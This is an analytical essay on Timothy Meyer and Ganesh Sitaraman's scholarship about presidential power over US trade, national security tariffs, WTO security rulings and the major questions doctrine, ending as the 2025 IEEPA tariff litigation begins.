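# Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman on national security and economic law

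## Who controls trade: the first joint work, 2018 to 2019

Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman are American law professors who have written together since 2018 about who controls US foreign trade. Meyer teaches at Duke University and practiced law at the State Department before entering academia. Sitaraman teaches at Vanderbilt University and works on constitutional law and economic inequality. They argue that presidents have acquired powers over trade that the Constitution gives to Congress, largely because judges and legislators came to think of trade as part of foreign policy. They say trade policy has lost public support as a result. They accept that some trade questions bear on national security, but dispute that this determines which branch of government should decide them.

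### The trade order and its exceptions

The trading system they write about dates from 1947, when twenty-three countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Its members cut their tariffs, the taxes on imports, in successive rounds of bargaining, and each member extended its cuts to all the others. The World Trade Organization (WTO) absorbed the agreement in 1995 and gave it a dispute process whose rulings a losing country could no longer block. Article XXI of the GATT, the security exception, lets a member break the rules to protect its essential security interests. Governments long made little use of it. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* (Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis, 2024) describes the GATT security exceptions as "practically in hibernation until recently".

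People who call this order "neoliberal" are usually its critics. In The Week's *How to fix America's dysfunctional trade system*, a favorable article about the two professors' proposals, the word refers to trade pacts that often gave corporations a way around the state. The economic idea behind the term is that lower trade barriers are good because they raise total national wealth, regardless of who in the country receives it. The historian Quinn Slobodian argues that neoliberals also wanted to put international bodies in charge of economic policy, beyond the reach of domestic politics. Meyer and Sitaraman cite Slobodian but mostly write "liberalization".

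Article I of the U.S. Constitution gives Congress the power to set import duties and to regulate commerce with foreign nations. No matching clause gives the president these powers. Meyer and Kathleen Claussen, a trade scholar at Georgetown University, later wrote an article on this point, summarized in the Legal History Blog's *Claussen and Meyer on the Foreign Commerce Power* (2026). A president who wants to change a tariff therefore needs a delegation, a statute by which Congress hands over some of its power.

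Congress has passed many laws giving the president power over trade. Under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the president may restrict imports of a product if the Secretary of Commerce finds that they threaten national security. The section doesn't limit the kind of barrier or how long it lasts, and its definition of national security includes the economic welfare of individual industries. President Trump used it in March 2018 to put tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum. By October 2025, fourteen Section 232 cases were under way, according to the IELP Blog's *Beware the "Securitization" of Trade Policy* (2025), and they extended even to upholstered wooden products. Securitization here means treating economic questions as matters of national security.

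Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the administration impose tariffs if it determines that a foreign trade practice is unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory. The tariffs may last as long as the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, thinks appropriate. In a WTO dispute that ended in 2000, the United States promised to stop retaliating under Section 301 on its own authority. But Congress never changed the statute, and the United States later used it to impose the first broad tariffs on China.

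The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. Under the act, a president who declares an emergency can block or regulate transactions with foreigners. In 2019 Trump threatened to use it to impose tariffs on Mexico to reduce illegal migration. Whether the act permits tariffs at all became the central question of the litigation of 2025 and 2026. According to *Trade and Wars* (2021), the number of security tariffs in Trump's first term, and the variety of purposes behind them, had no precedent before or after Congress passed these statutes. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, points out that most other trade laws come with conditions, such as proof of injury from imports, time limits, caps on the remedy, and court review. Congress attached few of these to the security laws.

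Claussen explained in Lawfare, a legal affairs site, that since the first half of the twentieth century Congress has regularly delegated powers to eliminate tariffs through agreements and, as an exception to this general policy of freer trade, powers to impose them when security requires. The 1962 act contains both, since Congress used it to widen President Kennedy's power to cut tariffs and also to enact Section 232. In *Trade's Security Exceptionalism* (2020), Claussen concludes that a president does not act illegally merely by departing from free trade, because Congress built the exceptions into the system. Yet Claussen also concludes that the statutes have been misunderstood and have drifted from their original purposes.

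### Two ways of seeing trade

Meyer and Sitaraman (2019), in *Trade and the Separation of Powers*, trace the same drift over a longer period. They describe two "paradigms", each defined by the purpose of trade policy, the part of the Constitution that governs it, and the branch better suited to handle it. In the domestic economics paradigm, trade policy exists to raise revenue, build up industries and protect wages. It belongs under Article I, and Congress is the right body to bargain over it. In the foreign affairs paradigm, trade policy is a way to deal with other countries by rewarding allies, punishing enemies and opening markets. It belongs under Article II, which covers the president's powers, and the president should run it.

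Either paradigm is compatible with high or low tariffs. A government can cut tariffs for domestic reasons, such as exposing a monopoly at home to foreign competition, or raise them as an act of diplomacy.

The domestic view prevailed from the founding into the early twentieth century. Congress set the rates itself, in minute detail. The McKinley Tariff of 1890 has entries for bone-char, camphor and blue vitriol. Tariffs also funded the government. Customs and excise taxes made up 90 percent of federal revenue in 1880, but only 25 percent by 1930, after the introduction of the income tax. That year Congress passed the Smoot-Hawley Tariff, which raised average rates by about a fifth. Other countries retaliated, trade collapsed, and politicians blamed the act for much of the hardship that followed, more than the economic studies that Meyer and Sitaraman cite would support. Four years later Congress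 passed a three-page statute that let President Roosevelt cut rates by up to half in deals with other countries, without congressional approval of those deals.

Several things then kept power over trade in the White House. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Supreme Court developed what scholars call foreign affairs exceptionalism, the view that courts should apply looser limits to the executive in foreign relations. American factories had survived the war intact, so cheap imports worried few voters, and trade agreements seemed a useful weapon in the Cold War. President Truman relied on the 1934 statute to join the GATT. Each time Congress renewed that statute in the 1950s, it added that it neither approved nor disapproved of the GATT, which Meyer and Sitaraman treat as an example of abdication.

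Meyer and Sitaraman's most contested historical claim is that fast track reduced Congress's role in trade. Under this procedure, created in 1974, the president negotiates a trade agreement and Congress votes yes or no, without amendments. Many legal scholars saw it as Congress taking power back, but Meyer and Sitaraman compare it with the earlier rules. Before 1974, the president had no special authority to negotiate over nontariff barriers, such as product standards and safety rules. An agreement on those had to go through Congress as an ordinary bill, open to amendment, and after the trade round of the 1960s Congress refused to carry out an agreement on customs valuation that President Johnson had negotiated. Their claim seems right, at least about nontariff barriers, which were the subject of most later disputes.

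Meyer and Sitaraman argue that from the 1980s even the foreign policy reasons for lowering trade barriers weakened, and presidents pursued lower barriers for their own sake. The executive branch negotiated the terms of China's entry into the WTO and cast the American vote for it in 2001. Congress had no formal vote on the accession. Economists have since linked the rise in Chinese imports to large losses of factory jobs. By 2016 Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton all opposed the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a twelve-country agreement that President Obama defended mainly as a way to write the rules before China did. The government forecast that the TPP would add 0.15 percent to annual output after fifteen years.

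Meyer and Sitaraman argue that presidential control produced more trade agreements and less support for them. History supports this causal claim only in part, and the case of China fits it poorly. To avoid breaching its WTO duties, the United States needed a statute permanently granting China normal tariff treatment, so Congress had leverage over the decision that did the most damage to factory towns. Congress went along with the president. It passed the statute in 2000 and, as Meyer and Sitaraman concede in a footnote, attached no conditions beyond some monitoring.

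### Speed, secrecy and the national president

Defenders of presidential control usually begin with Alexander Hamilton, who wrote in 1788 that one man can act with more "secrecy, and dispatch" than an assembly. They add that the executive has the experts. Meyer and Sitaraman reject this second argument because the executive also knows more than Congress about drugs, banks and pollution, yet nobody infers that Congress should stop legislating on them.

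Meyer and Sitaraman reply that speed hardly matters in trade negotiations. The round that created the WTO ran from 1986 to 1994. Some domestic events, such as a financial crisis, call for much faster action, so they find it more useful to distinguish emergencies from other matters than foreign affairs from domestic ones. This answer is convincing for trade agreements but weaker for sanctions. If Congress debated a freeze on foreign assets for a month, the target would have a month to move its money. A rule based on emergencies also depends on who declares them, and under IEEPA that is the president.

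On secrecy, Meyer and Sitaraman cite the Federal Farmer, a pseudonymous writer who argued during the ratification debates that treaties of peace and alliance generally need secrecy, while commercial treaties generally do not, because they act directly on people's property and on domestic law. Yet the executive now classifies draft trade agreements until the whole text is final, although the foreign government negotiating them has already read them. So have corporate executives and industry lobbyists, who made up 85 percent of the 566 members of the TPP's advisory committees. It is hard to see what security interest this secrecy serves. But the government does have a legitimate reason for secrecy when its evidence for a trade restriction comes from intelligence on a rival's weapons program.

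The other standard defense of presidential control over trade is that the president answers to the whole nation, while members of Congress answer only to their districts. Meyer and Sitaraman think this assumes its conclusion. Its proponents equate the national interest with total wealth, note that presidents have favored freer trade, and conclude that presidents represent the nation. But a president needs only a winning coalition, and can reward it. The presidency is also no harder to capture than Congress. A small manufacturer or a union local can try 535 members of Congress but only one White House, where access is scarce and goes to those who can afford it. Meyer and Sitaraman see Congress's local loyalties as the way the losers from trade get a hearing before a deal is done.

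This is the most original and least tested part of the article. Their evidence that the presidency is the more captured branch comes chiefly from the TPP, and they offer no equally close study of Congress, whose members wrote Smoot-Hawley by trading favors for local industries. In a shorter piece they say only that the executive is "arguably more captured". They do establish the more modest claim that both branches favor particular interests. That is enough to shift the burden of proof, because the choice between the branches cannot rest on the idea that one of them is impartial.

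### The first China tariffs

On March 22, 2018, Trump announced tariffs on a wide range of Chinese goods under Section 301. The next day, in *The Power to Declare Trade War*, Meyer and Sitaraman (2018) asked why a president could start a trade war without any formal role for Congress. They answered that free trade advocates had designed the system that way, putting few checks on presidents because they trusted them to lower trade barriers. An agency that sets a clean air standard must publish a draft and respond to public comments, but the steel investigation under Section 232 was so closed that the public learned which products it covered only after the results came out. Trump reportedly doubled the China tariffs on his own, from the $30 billion his staff had recommended to $60 billion.

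Claussen's account makes their answer more precise. Free traders drafted the tariff-raising powers deliberately, and Congress attached them to the tariff-cutting powers as exceptions. Trump preferred to use the exceptions. In August 2018 he doubled the steel tariff on Turkey to 50 percent, in part to win the release of a detained American pastor, and nothing in Section 232 clearly prevented him from doing so.

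Meyer and Sitaraman both rejected a return to the old consensus on trade liberalization. In the subtitle of their 2018 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *A Trade Policy for All*, they argue that liberalization "should be a means, not an end". They link both Trump's victory in the industrial Midwest and Britain's vote to leave the European Union to anger over trade and lost control of economic decisions. In ProMarket's *What Comes After Trickle Down Trade Liberalization*, they call the older approach a "trickle-down theory" that is "broken beyond repair". They say it brought growth to some regions while others lost the jobs that had supported a middle-class life. They disagreed with Trump more about power and method than about whether trade had hurt people.

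As a remedy for security tariffs, Meyer and Sitaraman discuss with approval a bill by Senator Bob Corker, a Republican, that would have turned a president's decision under Section 232 into a proposal that Congress had to put to a quick yes-or-no vote. The president would have needed a simple majority before a tariff took effect, whereas today it takes effect at once and opponents need two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto. The quick vote also meets the objection about speed, at least where a wait of some weeks does no harm. They also argue that Congress may forbid a president to withdraw from a trade agreement, and that no president can cancel the statute that implements one.

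In *A Blueprint for a New American Trade Policy*, Meyer and Sitaraman (2018) make ten recommendations. One is to redesign the trade bureaucracy so it can pursue economic and security aims together. Others are to limit the president's power to start trade wars, to make trade with the United States conditional on action against tax havens, and to tax the winners from trade while helping the regions that lost.

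All of this depends on a willing Congress, and Meyer and Sitaraman admit that Congress showed little willingness in 2018. They were more confident about the direction of politics. They wrote that worry over China and other threats made it "tempting to revert to a trade policy dominated by foreign policy considerations", but they expected opportunity, equality and the sharing of gains to dominate instead. Within a few years, both parties in Washington had given security against China a much larger place in trade policy than Meyer and Sitaraman had expected.

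## The turn from open trade to economic security, 2020 to 2023

Meyer and Sitaraman (2023) give their account of this change in *The National Security Consequences of the Major Questions Doctrine*, an article about how American courts read statutes. The first part describes how governments came to fight one another with sanctions, tariffs, investment bans and similar tools. Meyer and Sitaraman call this economic warfare and trace it to two trends.

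One reason for the turn to economic security is that great powers avoid fighting each other directly. The world wars showed that industrial states could not keep such a war limited, and nuclear weapons made the prospect worse, so the Cold War powers fought through proxies in places like Vietnam and Afghanistan. After the Soviet collapse, wars over territory seemed to be dying out. Then Russia attacked Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, while China pressed its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea. Russia and China both have nuclear weapons, so the United States and its allies looked for a response short of war.

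The other trend, economic interdependence, gave them one. Meyer and Sitaraman think Russia and China show that liberal thinkers were "at least partly wrong" in their long-held expectation that countries that trade together would not fight. Trade ties do help to keep the peace, but in a way those thinkers never intended, by letting one country punish another without sending an army. The United States has an unusual amount of this power because the dollar is the world's reserve currency.

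Here Meyer and Sitaraman borrow from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whose 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence* explains how governments gain power from global networks for payments and data. These networks run through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect) or cut an opponent off from it (the chokepoint effect). Meyer and Sitaraman adopt the conclusion but say little about the networks.

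Meyer and Sitaraman give one example from each of four administrations. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, George W. Bush's Treasury Department used its powers over sanctions and banking to shut terrorists out of the financial system. Barack Obama used sanctions from Congress, the executive branch, the United Nations and allied countries to push Iran into the 2015 nuclear agreement. Donald Trump began a tariff war with China, restricted American investment there and acted against foreign technology platforms. Joe Biden answered the invasion of Ukraine with sanctions and the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct industry toward defense needs. They conclude that the securitization of international economic affairs is "well underway".

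The four examples show presidents of both parties using the same kind of tool, but interdependence explains them better than the argument about nuclear weapons does. Only Russia in 2022 was a nuclear power seizing territory. Al-Qaeda and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the United States also fought al-Qaeda with troops. Trump's Section 301 tariffs were a response to Chinese practices on technology and intellectual property, not to an invasion.

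Part I of the 2023 article attributes the turn to economic weapons almost entirely to events abroad. It leaves out the domestic anger that Meyer and Sitaraman had described in 2018, which contributed a good deal to the tariff war with China, one of Part I's four examples.

Part I also does not examine how well economic pressure works. Meyer and Sitaraman call it "a valuable tool", and later concede that presidents sometimes care more about announcing a response than about its effect. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that in 2020 the tariffs lowered American output by 0.5 percent and average household income by $1,277, and restrictions on Russian imports contributed to record gasoline prices. Meyer and Sitaraman cite these costs to show that the measures are big enough to attract the courts' attention, but do not ask whether the benefits justified them.

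### China and the supply chains

Meyer and Sitaraman worry about China because it wants Taiwan, its subsidized exports threaten the renewable energy industries of developed countries, and it controls critical minerals that those countries need. Sitaraman (2020) had already written about this kind of leverage in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*, noting that China blocked tourism to South Korea after Seoul adopted an American missile defense system, and blocked imports from Norway after the dissident Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize.

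Sitaraman argues that large American technology companies add to this leverage, because those that depend on Chinese customers and factories are open to pressure from Beijing. He adds that if the government broke them up, some of the smaller successors would do without China. This last step is weak. Sitaraman concedes that monopoly profits could in theory make a company more independent, and that small firms with thin margins might need the Chinese market more. He replies that the giants are in fact eager to expand in China, but that doesn't show what their successors would do.

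The joint article's discussion of supply chains starts with shortages of semiconductors, critical minerals, advanced batteries and medical supplies. President Biden issued an order on supply chains in February 2021, and the programs that followed aimed to increase production at home, and possibly in allied countries, and to reduce reliance on China and Russia. Biden also used the Defense Production Act to speed up the supply of vaccines and infant formula, and later of solar cells and heat pumps. The act refers to national defense but does not specifically mention medicines. Meyer and Sitaraman ask whether making ventilators is a security measure if military and civilian hospitals both use them, and whether building semiconductor factories is one when there is no crisis. They think nobody can clearly separate security measures from other economic measures.

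In these passages Meyer and Sitaraman evaluate the shift as well as report it. They write that the United States and its allies began "perhaps belatedly" to reduce their dependence on rivals, and they call such a reduction critical to a stronger response to aggression. They separately recommend that Congress write fuller and more precise statutes for economic weapons, though they doubt that it will. They offer no test for when dependence on a foreign supplier becomes dangerous, and without one a government can describe almost any import as a vulnerability.

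Later events support the worry about dependence itself. The IMF's *Rethinking Free Trade* (2026) reports that Chinese export licensing in April 2025 caused a shortage of rare earths that threatened production lines in the United States and elsewhere. Six months later China threatened to widen the controls. Europe's experience shows that a bloc can reduce its dependence, but also that waiting to do so is expensive. By 2025 Russia supplied only 3 percent of the European Union's oil imports and 13 percent of its gas imports, but the European Commission estimates that higher energy bills cut incomes by about €1,000 per person in 2021 and 2022.

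The Biden administration made its own version of the argument in April 2023, when the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, spoke at the Brookings Institution of a "New Washington Consensus". According to American Affairs' *The Next Washington Consensus*, Sullivan said that policymakers under the old order had trusted too much in market efficiency, wrongly expected trade to make China more liberal, treated clean energy as a drag on growth and relied on trickle-down economics. He proposed a "modern American industrial strategy" in response. Meyer and Sitaraman had attacked trickle-down trade policy in nearly the same words five years before, though they were asking what law allowed such a strategy, while Sullivan was describing what an administration intended to do.

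This may not have been a consensus. Du (2024), in *International Economic Law in the Era of Great Power Rivalry*, reads the administration's speeches as putting rivalry with China at the center of economic policy, and expects the change to last. The essay in American Affairs is more skeptical, citing a divided Republican Party and large companies that stay quiet about China. It predicts that most trade across the Pacific will remain open, except in sensitive technologies such as advanced chips. The two readings are compatible if there was agreement on the threat but not on the remedy. Meyer and Sitaraman claim only agreement on the threat, writing that concern about China has "no particular partisan valence".

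### Foreign technology companies

The federal Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. Before Congress widened the committee's mandate in 2018, presidents had blocked five deals after its reviews, four of them since 2012. The last was a $130 billion bid by Broadcom, then based in Singapore, for the chip-maker Qualcomm.

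Trump went further with an order of May 2019, issued under IEEPA and other laws. It let the Secretary of Commerce block communications technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", and write the rules on which countries and products this covered. Meyer and Sitaraman read the order as letting a cabinet secretary build a whole legal regime without specific authorization from Congress. In August 2020 Trump also ordered bans on the Chinese-owned apps WeChat and TikTok. More than a hundred million Americans used TikTok each month. Users and TikTok sued, and Biden paused the bans and then revoked them.

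The joint article uses these orders to show how far presidents have stretched broad statutes. In *The Regulation of Foreign Platforms*, which he wrote alone, Sitaraman (2022) rejects the two views that dominated the TikTok debate. "Tech neoliberals" oppose any restriction because they believe it would threaten the open internet, which Sitaraman thinks is largely imaginary. "National security technocrats" want officials to examine each company, identify the specific danger and order a narrow remedy with audits, which he thinks are too hard to administer.

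The alternative is to treat platforms as the United States has long treated banks, broadcasters, airlines and power companies. Firms in these sectors tend toward monopoly, many other businesses depend on them, and they hold political power. Sitaraman traces limits on foreign control of such firms from Alexander Hamilton's plan for a national bank through later rules on radio, undersea cables, air travel and nuclear power. These limits usually applied to a whole sector. A foreign company needed a license to operate, its directors might have to be American citizens, and in some sectors its home country had to admit American firms on similar terms. Sitaraman would apply the same approach to technology, along with public investment and rules separating platforms from other lines of business.

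The law professor Alan Rozenshtein praised the history in Tech Policy Press' *TikTok, National Security and the First Amendment*. The policy that followed adopted only part of the proposal. In 2024 Congress passed a statute against "foreign adversary" ownership of certain internet services, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025. Goldman notes in *Supreme Court Upholds TikTok Ban, and Domestic and Foreign Censors Rejoice* that the law names TikTok and its owner, ByteDance. A contributor to LPE Project's *Six Reactions to the Proposed TikTok Ban* objected that the bill singled out one foreign company and placed no public-utility duties on anyone. That complaint is fair by Sitaraman's standards. Congress supplied the authority that Trump's orders had lacked, but it started with one firm rather than the sector.

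### The security rulings at the WTO

Meyer and Sitaraman also make a claim about international law that was already out of date. They write that governments have "moved effectively to repurpose" old security exceptions for modern conflicts, and that international tribunals have so far generally upheld security defenses. They cite WTO rulings from 2019, when Russia successfully defended restrictions on traffic from Ukraine, and 2020, when Saudi Arabia partly succeeded in a dispute that arose from its blockade of Qatar.

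WTO panels ruled against the United States five times in December 2022. Four of the rulings, issued on December 9, were against its steel and aluminum tariffs, in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The panel in the Chinese case (2022) did not find that the United States had acted "in time of war or other emergency in international relations", as Article XXI requires. In an analysis on the website of Japan's trade ministry, the Japanese trade lawyer Tomohiko Kobayashi (小林) reads the panel as requiring that an emergency be at least comparable to war in gravity and that the trade measure be linked to it in time.

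The United States lost a fifth case on December 21, over origin labels. After China imposed a security law on Hong Kong in 2020, the United States required goods from the territory to be marked "China". It argued that Article XXI lets each country judge its own security needs and that no panel could review its decision. The WTO panel in the Hong Kong case (2022) disagreed and held that a panel may review whether an emergency exists. In a note on the ruling, *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, Chaisse and Olaoye (2023) report that the panel compared the facts with those of the two earlier cases, in which Russia and Ukraine had been in armed conflict and Saudi Arabia had cut diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar. The United States had done nothing similar to China or Hong Kong. Chaisse and Olaoye doubt that stronger evidence would have changed the outcome.

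The sentence about tribunals was wrong when the article appeared, and an early deadline can't explain the error, because the article cites a Supreme Court decision of June 2023. A count of two wins against five losses would overstate the error, since four of the losses concerned the same tariffs. But the pattern of rulings damages Meyer and Sitaraman's broad concept of economic warfare, which puts sanctions on Russia over Ukraine in the same category as peacetime tariffs and supply chain measures. Panels accepted the defense where there was fighting or a diplomatic rupture, and rejected it elsewhere. The sanctions would probably pass that test, but the peacetime tariffs and supply chain measures would be much less likely to.

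Their claim about what governments do holds up much better. AFP's *US rejects WTO verdict on its steel tariffs* (2022) reported that the United States rejected the four panel rulings against the tariffs the day they were issued. A spokesman for the Trade Representative told Semafor, in *WTO rules US can't say Hong Kong products are made in China*, that the United States would keep the labels on Hong Kong goods. In January 2023 the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear the cases because Washington had blocked the appointment of new members. The law firm Wiley's alert, *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, said the appeal put the steel disputes on hold indefinitely, so the United States did not have to change anything. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* recounts that a later panel ruled against China for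 retaliating against the steel tariffs, which the United States had kept in place.

### Abuse, good faith and what is left of trade law

Meyer and Sitaraman treat the steel tariffs as a plain attempt to manage the domestic economy. They cite a 2018 memo in which the Defense Department said that steel and aluminum imports did not impair its ability to get the metal it needed. Heath (2020), in *The New National Security Challenge to the Economic Order*, argues that cases like this distract from a deeper problem, which is that governments now sincerely regard pandemics, climate change, cybercrime and weak infrastructure as security threats. During the Cold War, security mostly meant conflict between states, and governments held back from using the exception because doing so was politically damaging. Neither restraint works well when the list of threats is open-ended. Heath argues that judges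 cannot solve the problem either, because they have no objective standard for telling a new but honest claim from a pretext.

The Hong Kong ruling is a useful test of this, because the American concern about repression there was real. The panel rejected the claim because the situation was not serious enough, so it never had to decide whether Washington was sincere. A strict test of seriousness therefore spares judges from assessing sincerity, which Heath thinks they cannot do. But it also rules out many honest claims, and a powerful country that believes its claim is honest will ignore the result. On balance the episode supports Heath, who looks for remedies between courts and politics, such as better administrative procedure at home and settlements that make countries bear the costs of their security measures.

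Garcia-Santaolalla (2026), in *Trade Law and Economic Security*, takes a calmer view and denies that recent American practice is a "wholesale departure" from trade law. Powerful countries have always used pressure, for example by extracting "voluntary" limits on exports. But negotiations and rulings are now less able to settle conflicts, partly because voters and industries in the major trading powers no longer accept the old commitments. Recent American agreements with Malaysia, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala and Argentina are still legal texts, but they are easy to leave, have thin institutions, and tie trade to varying degrees of alignment with American security priorities. The law in these agreements serves mainly to organize pressure and argument.

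Hong Kong's conduct gives this view some support. Its commerce secretary put exports to the United States at only 0.1 percent of the territory's total and said the case was meant to defend its status as a separate customs territory. Chaisse and Olaoye explain that the ruling recognized that status, even though the labels stayed. A ruling without effect is worth far less to a steel exporter, which needs the tariff removed. Garcia-Santaolalla is right that law has not disappeared, but it now mostly serves purposes other than those for which governments created the WTO.

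Much of Meyer and Sitaraman's description was therefore already familiar by 2023. Farrell and Newman had explained the mechanism, and Heath had seen the danger to trade rules. The description has since become commonplace. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) quotes the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, telling the World Economic Forum in Davos that great powers use "tariffs as leverage" and "supply chains as vulnerabilities to be exploited".

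Meyer and Sitaraman argue that if countries fight with banks, tariffs and factories, officials who regulate the economy become part of national defense, and a power that Congress granted for use abroad can reshape the domestic economy. They warn that special leniency for "foreign" measures would encourage presidents to "securitize" domestic policy. Other trade scholars mostly ask when a country may invoke security against its trading partners, but Meyer and Sitaraman ask who inside the country may do so. They answer, as they did in 2019, that the president needs a statute. Nearly every measure they describe rests on a broadly worded statute, so a court could take away the power to use these measures by reading the statutes narrowly.

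## Courts, presidents and the tariff cases, 2023 to 2026

American courts already have a rule for reading broad statutes narrowly, called the major questions doctrine. A judge first asks whether an executive action has vast economic and political significance. If it does, Congress must have clearly authorized that kind of action, and a loose phrase that could cover it is not enough.

In *The National Security Consequences of the Major Questions Doctrine*, Meyer and Sitaraman trace the doctrine to disputes about federal agencies. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 case, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court made an exception in 2000, when it refused to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes as drug devices, reasoning that Congress would not have given the agency so important a decision in such cryptic terms. By 2022, in *West Virginia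 v. EPA*, a case about power plant emissions, the exception had become a separate rule with the opposite presumption, under which an agency usually loses when the statute is unclear.

The Court has never said how significant an action must be, or whether economic significance alone is enough. Judges also consider novelty, meaning whether the executive has claimed the power before. Meyer and Sitaraman think this factor is most harmful in foreign conflicts, because a new kind of crisis may call for a new use of an old statute.

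### Why sanctions and tariffs count as major

The Court had already applied the doctrine to a pandemic ban on evictions and to a rule requiring workers to be vaccinated or tested. Meyer and Sitaraman argue that economic warfare often has larger effects than either. The China tariffs cost the average household an estimated $1,277 in 2020 and, by an estimate they cite, reduced employment by about 250,000 jobs. The steel and aluminum tariffs reduced employment by at least 75,000 jobs in industries that use those metals. The ban on Russian oil and gasoline stopped imports worth roughly $13 billion a year. President Carter's settlement with Iran, which freed the American hostages in 1981, wiped out more than $20 billion in claims by American investors.

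These numbers show that the measures are significant, but not that Congress failed to authorize them. Meyer and Sitaraman say Section 301 does not clearly authorize tariffs on most Chinese goods because it is about resolving trade disputes, but the section expressly mentions duties. They also call the 2018 steel tariffs unprecedented, since no president had used Section 232 for tariffs in fifty-six years. That is true only in a narrow sense, because in 1976 the Supreme Court upheld license fees on imported oil under the same section, and a fee on each imported barrel works much like a tariff.

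### The dilemma

If courts apply the doctrine to economic warfare, presidents lose some weapons and cannot rely on others. Without the power to block Iranian assets, Carter would have had much less to trade for the hostages. A government under sanctions might hold out, hoping an American judge would lift them. Officials might also drop lawful measures because they expect opponents to pick a friendly court and win an immediate injunction. Meyer and Sitaraman add that a president who cannot use sanctions may turn to drone strikes or limited air strikes. They give no case in which a legal obstacle to sanctions led to such strikes, so this part of the argument is speculative.

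Courts could avoid these harms by exempting foreign affairs from the doctrine. Meyer and Sitaraman give four reasons why that would fail:

- Judges would have to decide whether to classify the statute or the president's action. The doctrine concerns what Congress meant to delegate, which points to the statute, but many statutes cover both foreign and domestic matters. Calling the action foreign tells a judge nothing about what Congress meant.
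- Most major measures are both foreign and domestic. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act punishes bribes to foreign officials, but most of the companies it binds are American.
- Nine lawyers and their clerks are poorly equipped to separate a measure's foreign effects from its domestic ones.
- Presidents would adapt. If foreign affairs statutes escaped the doctrine, presidents would use them to pursue domestic aims.

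Carter's 1980 oil fee shows the risks of both applying the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs and exempting them from it. Carter used Section 232 to charge a fee on imported oil, under a scheme that shifted the cost onto domestic oil as well, because he wanted Americans to use less oil of any origin. A court applying the doctrine would probably have struck the fee down, since it raised fuel costs across the country and the statute did not mention domestic oil. But if the court had held that the power to "adjust" imports was too vague for so large a measure, a later president might have been unable to use a fee against a hostile oil exporter. A court that exempted foreign affairs would not have applied the doctrine to the fee, because Section 232 deals with imports and national security. The president would then have had something close to a national oil tax that Congress never passed.

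The dilemma is easier to avoid in this example than it seems, because a judge could hold that a charge on domestic oil does not adjust imports and leave true import fees alone. Meyer and Sitaraman concede in a footnote that an exemption would still allow such ordinary challenges. The exemption is therefore most dangerous when a statute is worded so broadly that an ordinary reading rules out very little.

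Meyer and Sitaraman prefer more precise legislation but think it unlikely. They also consider how courts could retreat from the strong version of the doctrine. Courts might ask whether a claimed power is too broad for the statute, instead of whether it matters greatly to the country. They might accept more general authorization, so that a power to restrict dangerous foreign investment would cover limits on Chinese investment in technology. Or they might treat Congress's long acquiescence as consent, as the Supreme Court did in 1981 when it upheld the Iran settlement.

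That last suggestion fits badly with their 2019 article, in which they treated Congress's silence about the GATT as abdication. They call these solutions second-best, but a court that reads silence as consent encourages Congress to stay silent, which they want it to stop doing.

Meyer and Sitaraman predicted that judges would become foreign policymakers, who might rule based on how important they thought a policy was, on ideology or, at worst, on which party held the White House. Meyer and Sitaraman expected an ideological court to favor measures against China over measures on climate change, and perhaps to favor policies that lower trade barriers over policies that raise them.

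### Presidents regulating alone

In *Presidential Regulation* (2025), Meyer and Sitaraman describe how presidents had used such statutes. They define presidential regulation as a president's use of his own statutory or constitutional powers to regulate the economy in ways "not explicitly contemplated or directed by Congress". In the more familiar practice, a president tells an agency how to use the agency's powers. Courts review a president's own acts more leniently than an agency's, and the president is exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets the rules agencies must follow on drafts and public comments.

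Richard Murphy's 2025 review in Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, lists eight cases from the article. They include the tariffs of 2018 and 2025, the use of the Defense Production Act for pandemic supplies and green energy, and Trump's restrictions on foreign equipment in the electricity grid. The list also includes Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to regulate artificial intelligence and his use of IEEPA to ban certain bulk sales of personal data. Meyer and Sitaraman find precursors as old as Washington's Proclamation of Neutrality, but argue that presidents made the practice normal only from 2017.

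Meyer and Sitaraman give four causes: gridlock in Congress, theories of strong presidential power on both right and left, the Supreme Court's harsher treatment of agencies, and its leniency in foreign affairs. The last two together create the incentive they warned about in 2023. But most of the eight cases began before *West Virginia v. EPA*, so the major questions doctrine in its present form cannot have caused them. Murphy suspects that the decay of Congress is the main cause, and that seems right. The Court's strictness toward agencies probably strengthened a temptation that presidents already felt.

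Meyer and Sitaraman argue that government becomes less open, less accountable and less stable when a president acts alone. The president then decides whom to consult and whom to favor.

In their article on the foreign commerce power, Meyer and Kathleen Claussen report that the government defended Trump's tariffs by arguing that judges should read tariff statutes so broadly that "even explicit limits should not apply". The government based this on the president's powers over foreign affairs and national security. If courts accepted the argument, more precise statutes would do little good, and Meyer and Sitaraman's preferred remedy would fail even if Congress were willing to act.

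### Learning Resources v. Trump

In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs. He put a 25 percent duty on most goods from Canada and Mexico, and a duty of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. In April he raised one of the rates on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent, and to 125 percent the next day. Small businesses and twelve states sued.

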